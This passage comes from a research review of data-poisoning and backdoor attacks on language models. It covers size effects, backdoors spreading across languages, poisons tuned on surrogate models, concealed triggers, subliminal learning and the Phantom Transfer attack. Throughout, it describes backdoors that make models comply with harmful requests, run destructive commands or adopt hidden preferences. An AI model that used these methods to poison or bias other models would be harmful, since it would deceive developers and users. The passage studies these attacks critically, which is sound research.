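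With Gemma 2 excluded, the size effect was significant for all three behaviours after five passes. Excluding Gemma 2, the only series that breaks the trend, is reasonable if few future models will resemble it.

Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned four OpenAI models, which responded unevenly to the two further kinds of data. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 moderately learned to comply with harmful requests. The backdoor for insecure code mostly failed, though GPT-4o mini learned it moderately at the highest poisoning rate. OpenAI has not published the sizes of these models, so the regression could not include them.

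The four models also cannot be ranked against each other, because OpenAI's automated checks blocked every version of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini that had trained on the harmful requests. The missing results may well be the worst ones. However, the checks did not consistently stop poisoned data.

### Are larger models easier to poison?

The two studies conflict less than their summaries suggest. Bowen and colleagues compared models within each series, while Sun and colleagues pooled all the families, so low scores for Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-9B lowered the average for mid-sized models. Within families, Sun and colleagues' table shows much the same pattern as Bowen and colleagues found. The ASR rises with size from Qwen-2-3B to Qwen-2-14B and from Qwen-3-4B to Qwen-3-8B. It rises slightly for Llama and falls slightly for Gemma 2, but both differences are small enough to be noise. Qwen-2-32B also scored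 below Qwen-2-14B, so the results are only weak evidence of a size effect.

The studies also measured different things. Sun and colleagues checked only whether a word appeared. Bowen and colleagues' scores for harmful requests and bias also depend on how specific and convincing the answers are, and larger models tend to write better answers. Suppose two models refuse all harmful requests before poisoning and comply with 60% of them afterwards. If the larger model's answers score 0.9 each and the smaller model's score 0.6, their average scores rise by 0.54 and 0.36, although both models comply equally often. Some of the size effect could therefore come from larger models' ability to write better answers rather than from greater susceptibility to poisoning.

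The planted behaviours may matter too. Bowen and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for a size effect. Larger models may learn more from each example, and they may lose their safety training more easily. The second reason could apply to harmful requests but not to mentioning a place in a poem. To separate the two, they propose testing whether the size trend is stronger for harmful behaviours than for harmless ones. The contrast with Sun and colleagues' results suggests that it is, but the two studies also differ in their models, clean data and number of poisons.

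Other studies that compare several behaviours find no stable ranking of models. *ToxScreen* tests models from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. A backdoor that switched off refusals worked 72% to 82% of the time at 8 and 12 billion parameters but was weak at 4 billion and below. A backdoor that made the model misclassify texts worked nearly every time at 1 and 4 billion. Llama-3.1-8B was the most susceptible model to the refusal backdoor but among the most resistant to the misclassification backdoor, which worked on it 2% to 15% of the time. A third backdoor, which changed the sentiment of answers, worked at 1, 4, 8 and 12 billion parameters but failed at 7 and 70 billion.

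According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which summarises a US government research programme on backdoors, an earlier benchmark indicated that larger models may be more vulnerable to certain backdoors. This trend may not apply to every poisoned behaviour, since Wan and colleagues had already found opposite size trends for two behaviours in the same three models. Larger models are probably somewhat easier to poison for some behaviours, including compliance with harmful requests, but size is a poor guide to how a particular model will respond to a particular poison. There is little evidence that making models larger protects them.

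### Older attacks rerun on small recent models

Li and colleagues reran several published attacks on Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. For some tests, they also used instruction-tuned versions of the two larger models. Size made no consistent difference. Yan and colleagues' attack, which makes a model add a harmless line to its Python code, succeeded 69.0% of the time on Llama-3.2-1B, 71.5% on Llama-3.2-3B and 64.5% on Qwen3-4B. Yan and colleagues had reported 39.6% for Alpaca.

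Li and colleagues also tried Yan and colleagues' other attack, which was meant to make the models negative about Joe Biden, but the models gave positive answers about 70% of the time and never gave negative ones. Li and colleagues had used OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1 to write the poisons, and suspect that its answers were less hostile than those of the model Yan and colleagues had used. GPT-5.1 also judged the results, and its criteria may have differed from the earlier judge's. Because this was method transfer, it does not show how the original poisons would affect these models.

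In two of the reruns, attack success rates alone can be misleading. In the first, Li and colleagues planted a backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests. The trigger raised compliance from 0% to 56% in the instruction-trained Qwen3-4B, but only from 78% to 84% in Llama-3.2-1B. Comparing only the rates with the trigger would make the Llama model look more vulnerable to the backdoor.

The second concerns a backdoor in agents that carry out instructions on a computer. When half of the training examples were poisoned, the backdoor worked every time in all five models. With 31 poisoned examples and 156 clean ones, it worked 90% of the time in Llama-3.2-1B, 20% in Llama-3.2-3B and never in Qwen3-4B. In the instruction-trained versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, it worked 70% and 15% of the time. Testing only the higher poisoning rate would have made the backdoor appear to transfer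 perfectly.

### A backdoor that spread to other languages

The reruns differed most from the original for backdoors that spread between languages. In *TuBA*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) poisoned fine-tuning data in one or two languages and tested the backdoor in others, translating the trigger sentence each time. When they poisoned only French or only Chinese data, GPT-4o refused reasonable requests in over 99% of triggered tests, averaged across 12 languages. The backdoor spread unevenly in BLOOM, an openly developed multilingual model with 7.1 billion parameters. When they poisoned Spanish and Indonesian data, BLOOM produced a planted brand name at least 97% of the time in five other languages and at most 2% of the time in the remaining five.

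Li and colleagues tried to plant a brand name with English or Chinese poisons, then tested the attack in languages they had not poisoned. They tested 24 combinations across three models and two methods of writing the poisons, and the attack success rate (ASR) was 0% in all of them.

| | GPT-4o in He and colleagues | BLOOM in He and colleagues | Models in Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Not published | 7.1 billion parameters | 1 to 4 billion parameters |
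| Poisons | 1,000 in one language | 1,000 in each of two languages | 200 in one language |
| Clean examples in other languages | None | 50,000 in ten languages | 4,000 in two languages |
| Planted behaviour | Refusal in the user's language | Brand name | Brand name |
| ASR in other languages | Over 99% on average, counting the poisoned language | 0% to 99.8% | 0% |

Li and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that their small models do not link languages closely enough for a backdoor to pass from one to another. Results from He and colleagues give this some support, because a backdoor that made the model refuse in the user's language had an average ASR nearly twice as high in the largest BLOOM model as in the smallest.

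However, the backdoor spread in the smallest BLOOM model, which has 560 million parameters, fewer than any model in the rerun. The largest BLOOM model averaged about 57% over the 12 languages, so the smallest averaged more than 28%. Even if the smallest always refused in the two poisoned languages, it must have averaged about 14% or more in the other ten. Small size alone therefore does not explain a result of exactly zero.

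The rerun was also a weak test, because some of the backdoors barely worked even in the language Li and colleagues had poisoned. For Llama-3.2-3B with English poisons, the ASR in English was at most 1.0%, so there was little to transfer to other languages. Chinese poisons worked considerably better in Chinese, so the zeros for those are more informative.

The GPT-4o test, by contrast, strongly favoured the attacker. A fifth of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, and none of the clean ones were in another language, so nothing in the data taught the model to answer triggered questions normally in a language such as German.

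Another comparison used models of similar size and the same training data. In *Char-mander Use mBackdoor! A Study of Cross-lingual Backdoor Attacks in Multilingual LLMs* (2025), Beniwal, Panda and colleagues trained models from three families to rate the toxicity of texts in six languages. They poisoned 1,000 of the 24,000 training examples so that a trigger word would change the rating. The poisoned examples were all in one language, and they repeated the experiment for each language.

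With one of the trigger words, the average attack success rate (ASR) in the poisoned language was 76% for Aya Expanse 8B, 92% for Llama-3.1-8B and 99% for Gemma-7B. In the other five languages, it averaged 0.8%, 15.0% and 14.5%, respectively. These cross-language rates varied a lot for Llama and Gemma. For example, Portuguese poisons gave Llama an ASR of 92.8% in German and 0.6% in Hindi.

The backdoor hardly spread in Aya Expanse, even though its developers built it specifically for use in many languages. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that better multilingual models are always more exposed. The result also depends on the trigger. With more common trigger words, Beniwal and colleagues saw no clear spread in Llama, and the spread in Gemma varied considerably with the number of poisons.

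### Why the models differ

The results from the 12 models show that none of these five families is immune to task-level poisoning. They do not explain why Mistral-7B had half the mean ASR of Qwen-2-14B, because the two models differ in size, pretraining data, tokenizer, design and earlier fine-tuning, and any of these could be responsible.

Models in a family share most of these features, so twelve models from five families provide closer to five independent observations of a family's effect than twelve. Comparing sizes within a series, as Bowen and colleagues did, removes some of the differences, but developers don't always train the small and large models in a series the same way. If distillation does explain the Gemma 2 results, their apparent size trend is an effect of training method.

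Scoring can also contribute to differences between families. He and colleagues found that two of their backdoors worked well in Gemma but seemed almost to fail in Llama 3, with an average ASR below 12%. This was partly because the test counted only English answers, while Llama 3 usually produced the planted behaviour in the user's language. Counting those answers too raised the ASR a good deal, though Llama 3 still scored below the other models.

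Comparing test languages within BLOOM keeps the model fixed, so it gives better evidence about causes than comparing BLOOM with Gemma. The backdoor transferred least to German, Russian, Japanese, Korean and Thai, which He and colleagues say were missing from BLOOM's pretraining data. This suggests that pretraining data matters, although the five languages also differ from the rest in other ways, such as their scripts.

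Training models of different sizes from scratch can isolate the effect of size. Souly and colleagues did this and found that roughly the same number of poisons worked at every size they tried. Graf and colleagues also pretrained their own models, and size made little difference at the highest poisoning rate before SFT.

The stage of training matters as well. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) trained models of four sizes on data that contained gibberish or sudden switches of language, and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The relationship between the amount of poison and the damage changed with model size and as training went on. The size effect that Bowen and colleagues found for bias emerged only late in training, so two researchers who poisoned the same models but stopped training at different points could disagree about whether size matters.

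## Poisons tuned on one model and tested on others

Models respond differently to the same poisons, so an attacker has a reason to tune the poisons to the victim model. An attacker who doesn't know the victim model can only tune them on a surrogate and hope that the two models respond alike. Researchers have tried this by rewriting poisons and by picking the best ones from a large pool. They have good evidence that some tuned poisons also work on models other than the surrogate, but much weaker evidence that tuning makes poisons more effective on those models.

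### What tuning can gain and lose

Suppose the lighthouse prankster has written 1,000 rhyming answers but can slip only 100 of them into the public instruction set. They can train a surrogate model on different sets of 100 and keep the set that gives the highest ASR. They can save time by using the surrogate's gradients to estimate how much each answer would help, or they can reword the answers until the estimates improve. In each case, they are using measurements of the surrogate to predict how another model will behave.

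Let $R_m(S)$ be the ASR of model $m$ after training on clean data and the poison set $S$. Let $S_A$ be the set tuned on surrogate $A$, $S_0$ an untuned set of the same size, and $\varnothing$ no poisons at all. On a victim $B$,

$$R_B(S_A) - R_B(\varnothing) = \big[R_B(S_0) - R_B(\varnothing)\big] + \big[R_B(S_A) - R_B(S_0)\big]$$

The left-hand side shows whether the poison still works, and the last bracket shows whether the tuning still helps. Suppose the victim rhymes on 5% of lighthouse questions after clean training, 50% after training on untuned poisons and 52% after training on tuned ones. The poison has transferred very well, but the tuning has added only 2 percentage points. A study that compared the tuned poisons only with clean training would report a gain of 47 points, and readers could easily credit all of it to the tuning.

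The tuning may lose its value on the victim because a set can do unusually well for reasons peculiar to the surrogate, such as how its tokenizer splits a phrase or what it already knew about lighthouses. Picking the top scorer favours these as well as qualities that would help on any model, such as clear and varied examples. If the success of different sets on the two models has correlation $\rho$, and the relationship is roughly linear, a set that scores $z$ standard deviations above average on the surrogate should score about $\rho z$ standard deviations above average on the victim. With $\rho = 0.3$, a set three standard deviations above average on the surrogate would be only about 0.9 above average on the victim.

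Wan and colleagues' mixed results with poisons chosen on a surrogate were already a mild warning of this.

### Behaviours that never appear in the poisoned text

Tuning matters most when the attacker wants to keep the trigger out of the poisons. In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2021) made a film title a trigger for a sentiment classifier, so that the classifier would label negative reviews containing the title as positive. The tuned poisons shared no tokens with the title, so a developer who searched the training data for it would not find them.

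Wallace and colleagues tuned the poisons on several surrogate models, trained from different random seeds and stopped at different points, to avoid fitting the poisons to one set of weights. They then tested the poisons on other models trained from new seeds. With 50 concealed poisons added to 67,439 training examples, these models misclassified 49% of negative texts containing the title. Concealment weakened the poisons considerably, since with 50 plain poisons that did contain the title, the figure was 100%.

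They also fine-tuned a small language model on about 50,000 online comments, aiming to make it write negatively about a brand of phone. A set of 150 concealed poisons made nearly 20% of its continuations negative.

In both experiments the surrogates and victims had the same architecture. Wallace and colleagues argued that an attacker could often guess the victim's architecture. They also expected later researchers to drop the assumption of a shared architecture, because other kinds of attack had transferred widely. Their results show that text tuned on one model can still work on another with a different random seed, which is the easiest kind of transfer.

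Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Soldier*, also varied the size of the model. Their intended use was benign, with a dataset's owner planting a secret in it and later checking whether someone else's model had learned the secret. Each secret was a meaningless prompt paired with a random response, neither of which appeared in the training data. The poisons were texts tuned so that training on them would push a model's weights in roughly the same direction as training on the secret.

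They pretrained models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters and tried every pairing of surrogate and victim, including pairs of the same size. The test used four secrets with one-token responses, and counted a secret as learned if its response was among the ten tokens the victim considered most likely. For the 135-million victim, they reported these p-values, each the probability of doing at least as well without having trained on the poisons:

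| Surrogate that made the poisons | p-value for the 135-million victim | Secrets learned, out of four |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | $8.13 \times 10^{-4}$ | 1 |
| 360 million | $2.48 \times 10^{-7}$ | 2 |
| 1.4 billion | $3.37 \times 10^{-11}$ | 3 |

The last column follows from the p-values. The vocabulary has 49,136 tokens, so a random token is in a model's top ten with probability $q = 10/49{,}136$, or about 0.0002. The probability of at least one hit in four is about $4q$, of at least two about $6q^2$, and of at least three about $4q^3$. These come to $8.1 \times 10^{-4}$, $2.5 \times 10^{-7}$ and $3.4 \times 10^{-11}$, which match the reported values.

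The p-values are therefore strong evidence that poisons made on a larger model also worked on a smaller one. The text never contained the secrets, so the tuning must have produced the effect. For this attack, testing whether the poison still works is the same as testing whether the tuning still helps.

The p-values are much weaker evidence for Bouaziz and colleagues' interpretation, that larger surrogates make better poisons. Of the eight secrets tested with the smallest and largest surrogates, one took hold with the smallest and three with the largest. If the two surrogates were equally good and four secrets took hold in total, the largest would account for at least three of the four 24% of the time.

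All three models also shared a tokenizer and a training corpus, and their training recipes were nearly the same. Bouaziz and colleagues say that transfer to another tokenizer is not guaranteed. A different tokenizer seems a serious obstacle, because the tuned poisons are near-gibberish whose effect depends on particular tokens. An ordinary text-quality classifier flagged all the tuned poisons. As in the earlier study, simply inserting the secret worked better than using tuned poisons.

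### Choosing the strongest set for Llama 3

An attacker willing to leave the trigger in the poisons can start from examples that already work and look for the best combination. Muhamed and colleagues did this for three backdoors in Llama-3-8B, which made the model refuse ordinary requests, answer them with a destructive command, or agree to harmful ones. They found ASRs from 3% to 80% depending on the set, so an attacker could gain a lot by choosing well.

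The method trains a small separate model on the results of many trial fine-tuning runs to predict a set's strength from its text. After 1,500 runs, the chosen sets had ASRs of 72% for refusal, 92% for the command and 67% for compliance. Random sets averaged 4%, 39% and 28%. Some of the gain came from trying many sets, as the best of 1,500 random sets reached 39%, 76% and 52%.

The predictions also carried over from short training runs to longer ones with more clean data and more poisons. Sets chosen this way reached 80%, 69% and 58%, compared with averages of 20%, 29% and 34% for random sets. But the model was still Llama-3-8B, and the researchers tested about ten shortlisted sets on the full training run before picking one, which an attacker who doesn't know the victim can't do.

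For the cross-model test, they kept ten chosen sets and ten random sets fixed for each backdoor and trained nine other models on them, five of them other Llama models and four from other families. This is fixed-data transfer, and the random sets provide an untuned comparison that many studies lack.

The measure was the loss on the planted response rather than ASR, and a lower loss means a stronger backdoor. The table gives the loss for the best random set minus the loss for the best chosen set, so a positive number means the chosen set produced the stronger backdoor.

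| Victim | Refusal | Command | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.16 | +0.02 | +0.03 |
| Llama-2-7B | −0.02 | −0.16 | −0.03 |
| Llama-2-13B | +0.01 | +0.02 | +0.03 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.04 | −0.08 | +0.12 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +0.03 | +0.76 | −0.16 |
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.00 | −0.07 | +0.03 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.03 | −0.43 | +0.20 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.03 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.07 |

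The chosen sets won on six of nine victims for refusal, six for compliance and four for the command. Muhamed and colleagues take this as a sign that what makes a set effective partly generalises across architectures. However, a fair coin would do about as well. The probability of six or more heads in nine tosses is

$$\frac{\binom{9}{6} + \binom{9}{7} + \binom{9}{8} + \binom{9}{9}}{2^9} = \frac{84 + 36 + 9 + 1}{512} \approx 25\%$$

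and the probability of four or more is about 75%. Taking the backdoors together, the chosen sets won 16 of 27 comparisons, and a coin would give at least 16 heads 22% of the time. With only nine victims, the chosen sets would have had to win on eight of them to make chance an unlikely explanation, at about 2%.

The sizes of the wins add little evidence. For refusal, the chosen set had a sizeable advantage over the random one only on Llama-3.1-8B, the direct successor of the surrogate. Every other difference was 0.04 or less, and on Gemma-2-9B the chosen set won by 0.001. For the command backdoor, the differences were large but went in both directions. If the loss is an average per token, as is usual, a loss of $L$ means the model gives each token of the planted response a typical probability of $e^{-L}$. On Mistral-7B, that probability was over 99% for the best random set and about 65% for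 the best chosen one.

Comparing the best of ten chosen sets with the best of ten random sets on each victim is also somewhat unrealistic. To know which set is best for Mistral, the attacker has to train Mistral on all ten, and an attacker who could do that would have little use for a surrogate. A more realistic attacker publishes only one set, so the average chosen set matters more than the best. The results on that measure are more favourable to tuning. For refusal and compliance, many chosen sets had a lower loss, averaged over the nine victims, than the average random set. Results for the command backdoor were mixed, and its best chosen set averaged 0.927 of the random mean, compared with 0.936 for the best random set.

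Two of the three backdoors probably benefit somewhat, but the benefit looks small compared with the gains on Llama-3-8B. Even those gains were fragile, since doubling the clean data or changing how training was batched could alter them drastically.

It is harder to say whether the poisons still worked at all, because the researchers reported no ASRs for the cross-model test and no losses for clean-trained controls. The losses for the refusal backdoor ranged from 0.22 on Mistral-7B to about 2.0 on Llama-2-7B, for both chosen and random sets. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to a typical probability of 14% per token, so Llama-2-7B may have barely learned the backdoor. This was a hard test of whether the poisons would work, because it used only two to five of them, counts the researchers had picked as the smallest that gave Llama-3-8B a noticeable ASR.

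Small changes matter a lot near such a threshold. When the researchers built up a refusal set for Llama-3-8B one example at a time, the ASR was 0% with two examples, 33% with three and 76% with four. Four copies of the best example gave 0%. If one of the four examples had slightly less effect on another model, the set might miss the threshold there, which would explain why a set that is excellent for one model can be ordinary for another.

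The chosen sets only sometimes had a larger advantage on victims from the surrogate's family. For the command backdoor, their average advantage was 0.09 on the Llama victims and −0.03 on the others. In the table, though, the Llama advantage comes entirely from Llama-3.2-3B, and the average for the other four Llama models is −0.05. For refusal and compliance, the advantage was about the same inside and outside the family.

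Muhamed and colleagues also checked whether the same ten random sets ranked in a similar order across pairs of models. The rankings for Mistral and Qwen3 were more alike than those for Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, although only the Llama models share a family. An attacker therefore could not find a good surrogate simply by picking a model from the victim's family, and a defender could not assume that a poison tuned on a distant family would be badly matched to their model.

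### Influence scores computed on another model

Running hundreds of trial trainings takes a lot of compute, so many researchers instead use a model's gradients to estimate the effect of each example. This estimate, called an influence score, is a refined version of the product of gradients that explains why a poison affects new questions. Because gradients are specific to a model, one would expect a model's own scores to be the best guide to poisoning it.

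Muhamed and colleagues tested this with an established score called TRAK. They computed it on ten models, built poison sets from each model's scores, and trained all ten models on those sets. For all three backdoors, the strongest set for each model came from another model's scores.

They conclude that influence is specific to a model and doesn't produce transferable selections. The result fits that conclusion poorly, because if the scores were accurate but specific to one model, the set chosen with each victim's own scores should have worked best on it. The more natural reading is that the scores were a poor guide for every model, so it hardly mattered which model they came from. Each victim was tested with one set of its own and nine from other models. If all ten were equally good, its own would come first a tenth of the time. The chance of that never happening in 30 cases is $0.9^{30}$,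 or about 4% if the cases are independent, which is fairly unlikely but not extraordinary.

Other results from the same study support this reading. On Llama-3-8B, TRAK never identified the single most effective example. For compliance, its ranking of single examples had a slight negative correlation with their true strength (rank correlation −0.17), and the sets it picked had an ASR of 0%, while random sets averaged 28%. For refusal, its ranking was moderately accurate (+0.52). An attacker using these scores on a surrogate could choose weaker poisons than one who picked at random, and might not realize that they were weaker.

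### Harmful examples tuned on Llama 2

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) report what look like the strongest transfer results in *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection*. They studied fine-tuning that weakens a chatbot's refusals in general, without a trigger. They rewrote a pool of harmful questions and answers to look innocuous and well written, while using a surrogate model's gradients to keep the effect on training close to that of openly harmful text.

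They tuned 100 examples on Llama2-7B-Chat and trained other models on the same examples, mixed with 1,900 clean ones. A separate model then rated these models' answers to 330 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5. The paper's transfer results compare these scores only with the models' scores before any fine-tuning. Its main results include better controls for three of the five models, and the table below combines these controls with the transfer results.

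| Victim | Before fine-tuning | After clean examples only | After examples tuned on Llama2-7B | After examples tuned on the victim itself | After untuned, openly harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 1.13 | 2.25 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 4.42 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 1.69 | 2.20 | 2.85 | 3.42 | 4.36 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 1.28 | 2.74 | 3.97 | 3.94 | 4.64 |
| Llama2-13B-Chat | 1.10 | Not tested | 3.37 | Not tested | Not tested |
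| Llama2-70B-Chat | 1.11 | Not tested | 2.08 | Not tested | Not tested |

Clean fine-tuning alone made the chatbots considerably less safe, so the first column of scores is a misleading baseline. The poison clearly still worked on Qwen2 and Llama3. Compared with clean fine-tuning, the transferred examples raised the score by 0.65 on Qwen2 and 1.23 on Llama3, both more than the 0.30 rise on the surrogate itself.

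The 13-billion-parameter Llama2 model probably responded to the poisons too, since its score rose by 2.27, far more than clean data raised the score of any of the three models tested with it. The 70-billion model's score rose by 0.97, which is within the range that clean data produced in other models, so the poisons may not have caused the rise. Li, Chen and colleagues also trained the two larger models with LoRA and fully fine-tuned the others, so differences between model sizes could also come from the training recipe. When they trained the 70-billion model on the 100 poisons alone, it scored 3.77, but there is no clean control for that result either.

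Untuned, openly harmful examples did much better than the tuned ones on the models with available figures. They scored 4.36 on Qwen2 and 4.64 on Llama3, and they also did better when the victim models trained on poisons alone. The comparison is inexact, because the tuned examples were the best 100 rewrites from a pool of 500, and only 100 of those 500 came from the openly harmful set. But the gap is so wide that tuning evidently did not make the poisons stronger. Li, Chen and colleagues did not run the untuned examples on the two larger Llama2 models, so the effect of tuning there is unknown. Rewriting did make the poisons more likely to keep their effect when a developer first discards low-quality data, and this advantage carried over to Qwen2 and Llama3.

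Examples tuned with Qwen2 as the surrogate raised its score to 3.42, while those tuned on Llama2 raised it to 2.85. With 330 requests, the standard error of each score is roughly 0.1, so the choice of requests is unlikely to explain the gap, though another training run might change it. On Llama3, the two sets produced nearly equal scores.

Li, Chen and colleagues extended this comparison to every pairing of the three smaller models. For a given victim and test condition, changing the surrogate moved the score by 0.11 to 0.74, and they conclude that the attack is not very sensitive to the surrogate. This could mean that tuning transfers almost perfectly, but the result would look the same if the gradient-based part of the tuning made little difference anywhere.

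One of their tests gives some support to the second explanation. They left out the tuning stage that used only the surrogate's gradients, although a later stage still made some use of them. With clean data mixed in, the score on the surrogate, Llama2-7B, went from 2.55 to 2.54. Leaving the stage out did lower the score when the model trained on poisons alone, from 3.58 to 3.15, and also after heavy filtering. But in the ordinary mixed case, the stage had no measurable benefit on the surrogate that could have transferred to another model. Much of what transferred may therefore have come from the harmful source material and the language model that rewrote it, rather than from anything specific to Llama2.

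## Poisoned data generated by another language model

A language model can, without the gradient calculations used in *Winter Soldier*, write poisons that never mention the behaviour they plant. Developers often train one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher, as a cheap way to pass on skills. If the teacher has an odd preference, the student may pick that up too, even from text that seems unrelated to it. An attacker could exploit this by giving a teacher a preference and publishing its output as an ordinary dataset, in which case the student trained on it is the victim model.

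Whether the student model has to come from the teacher's family seems to depend on the kind of text the teacher generates. Lists of numbers transfer a preference strongly to a copy of the same model, but weakly or not at all to other models. Prose answers to open-ended questions can transfer a preference between families, though very unevenly.

### Preferences carried by lists of numbers

Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the original study's main experiment, in which a model told to love owls wrote sequences of numbers. Cloud and colleagues filtered out anything that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on the rest. The copy then showed the same preference for owls. Training on code or written-out reasoning had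 the same effect.

In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) repeated the experiment with 30,000 lists of numbers for each animal. After training, Llama-3.1-8B named its teacher's favourite animal in almost all its answers. But the effect can be fragile even within one model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that it weakened or vanished when the student's system prompt (the instructions that precede a user's question) differed between fine-tuning and testing.

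Early results showed almost no transfer between model families. Draganov and colleagues reported that a Qwen model's score fell to nearly zero when it was trained on data from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

### Why the theorem needs a shared starting point

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that fits this pattern. It applies to a teacher and student that start from the same weights, as *Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026) explains. If the student takes one gradient step on any output of the teacher, the change in its weights has a non-negative inner product with the teacher's own change, meaning the two changes either point in broadly the same direction or are at right angles. The student's first step therefore cannot go against the change that gave the teacher its trait, whatever the teacher writes about.

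Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, give the core of the argument in a few lines. Suppose the lighthouse prankster makes a Llama model love lighthouses and has it write lists of numbers. Let $\theta_0$ be the original weights and $\Delta$ the small change that created the preference. Let $J$, the Jacobian, be the table of how fast each of the model's outputs changes with each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from those of an untouched copy by about $J\Delta$. Training the copy to close this gap changes its weights by about

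$$\delta \approx \eta\, J^\top J \Delta$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The inner product with the teacher's change is

$$\Delta \cdot \delta \approx \eta\, \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

This is zero only if the teacher's change does not affect the outputs. If $\Delta$ came from a training step that strengthened the preference for lighthouses, any small step that has a positive dot product with $\Delta$ strengthens it too.

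Because the teacher and student share a starting point, they differ only by the effect of $\Delta$, and the same $J$ turns the teacher's change into outputs and those outputs back into a change in the student. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) traces the guarantee to this repeated use of $J$, because a matrix multiplied by its own transpose can never reverse a direction.

A student that starts from different weights than the teacher has a different Jacobian, $K$. The part of its step that comes from the teacher's preference is about $\eta K^\top J \Delta$. The inner product of this with $\Delta$ is no longer a square, so it can be positive or negative. If the two models have different architectures, the inner product is undefined because their weights don't correspond. A preference for lighthouses might make 418 slightly more common in the Llama's lists, but the weights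 that make 418 more common in a Qwen might have no connection with lighthouses.

The theorem covers a single small step, but real training takes many. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, studied multi-step training in small networks that recognise handwritten digits. The student trained only on teacher outputs unrelated to digits, yet it classified 55% of digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. In 78% of training steps, the student moved partly in the direction that improves digit recognition. The alignment was weak, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075 (1 means identical directions), but it was enough because it persisted. When Kitkana and Arora removed the aligned part, accuracy fell to 10%.

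The theorem gives only a sufficient condition, so it does not rule out transfer between models that start differently. When Brockers and colleagues randomised the student's hidden layers in the same digit task, and even when they changed its design, it could still learn from the teacher as long as the two models' output layers matched. This condition is hard to meet for language models from different families, which usually have different tokenizers and separately trained output layers.

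### How much number lists carry to other models

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (October 2026) varied what the teacher and student had in common. They used small base models from two suites, Pythia and OLMo, and trained control students on number lists from models without the teacher's preference for an animal. The table gives the share of students more likely to name that animal than any control student, and the median rise in that probability among only those students.

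| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, same initial weights, different corpus | 37% | 2.1 points |
| OLMo, different initial weights, same corpus | 48% | 3.4 points |
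| OLMo, different initial weights and corpus | 37% | 2.5 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Some transfer occurred in every condition. Between Pythia and OLMo, 774 students beat every control, and chance alone would produce more than 229 only 5% of the time. Transfer therefore does not strictly require a shared start. But 86% of the students in that condition did not beat every control, and those that did usually gained very little. "Near zero" is still a fair description of the transfer an attacker with one attempt at an unknown model can expect from number lists.

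The initial weights in the table are the random weights from before pretraining, whereas the shared start in the theorem is the pretrained model from which both teacher and student are fine-tuned. Two Pythia models with the same random weights but a different data order have different weights by the end of pretraining, so the theorem does not cover them. This may be why they show much less transfer than two copies of one pretrained model.

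Most of the detailed experiments used models with only 160 million parameters. For Pythia, the strongest cross-model results also tended to come after long training that damaged the student's general language ability, which a developer might notice.

Transfer was more consistent when the student trained on the teacher's full list of next-token probabilities. With this training, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, including pairs of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. An attacker who can only plant text cannot supply those probabilities, so this result mainly concerns developers who distil one of their own models into another.

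### Phantom Transfer

Draganov and colleagues got much larger effects between families by replacing the numbers with prose. In their attack, Phantom Transfer (published in February 2026 and later revised), the teacher answers ordinary requests from the Alpaca instruction set. It has hidden instructions to favour a particular subject and must also be concise. The researchers then discard answers that refer to the subject, directly or indirectly. The remaining data looks like an attempt to teach brevity.

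The teachers were Gemma-3-12B and GPT-4.1, and the four targets were Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin and the United Kingdom. The main students were GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-13B. In nearly every combination, the student came to prefer the target, while controls trained on clean data did not. After training on a random 90% of Gemma-3's answers, GPT-4.1 named the target as its favourite 80% of the time for Reagan, 64% for Catholicism, 50% for the UK and 33% for Stalin. GPT-4.1 failed as a teacher for Stalin, possibly because its safety training kept it from adopting the role.

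The revised version added three students, each trained on 20,000 examples from Gemma-3-12B. All the clean-trained controls scored 0%.

| Student | Reagan | Catholicism |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 6% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen3-14B | 96% | 12% |

This is fixed-data transfer. It affected every student, but its strength varied enormously. The ranking of the students also depended on the poison. Qwen3 had the highest score for Reagan and the lowest for Catholicism. Gemma-4 barely responded to the Reagan data, even though it comes from the same developer as the teacher.

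If each figure comes from the usual set of 50 questions, Gemma-4 named Reagan three times and Qwen3 48 times. The choice of questions cannot explain a gap that wide. Another training run might still change the individual figures, since Draganov and colleagues could test significance only on results pooled across runs.

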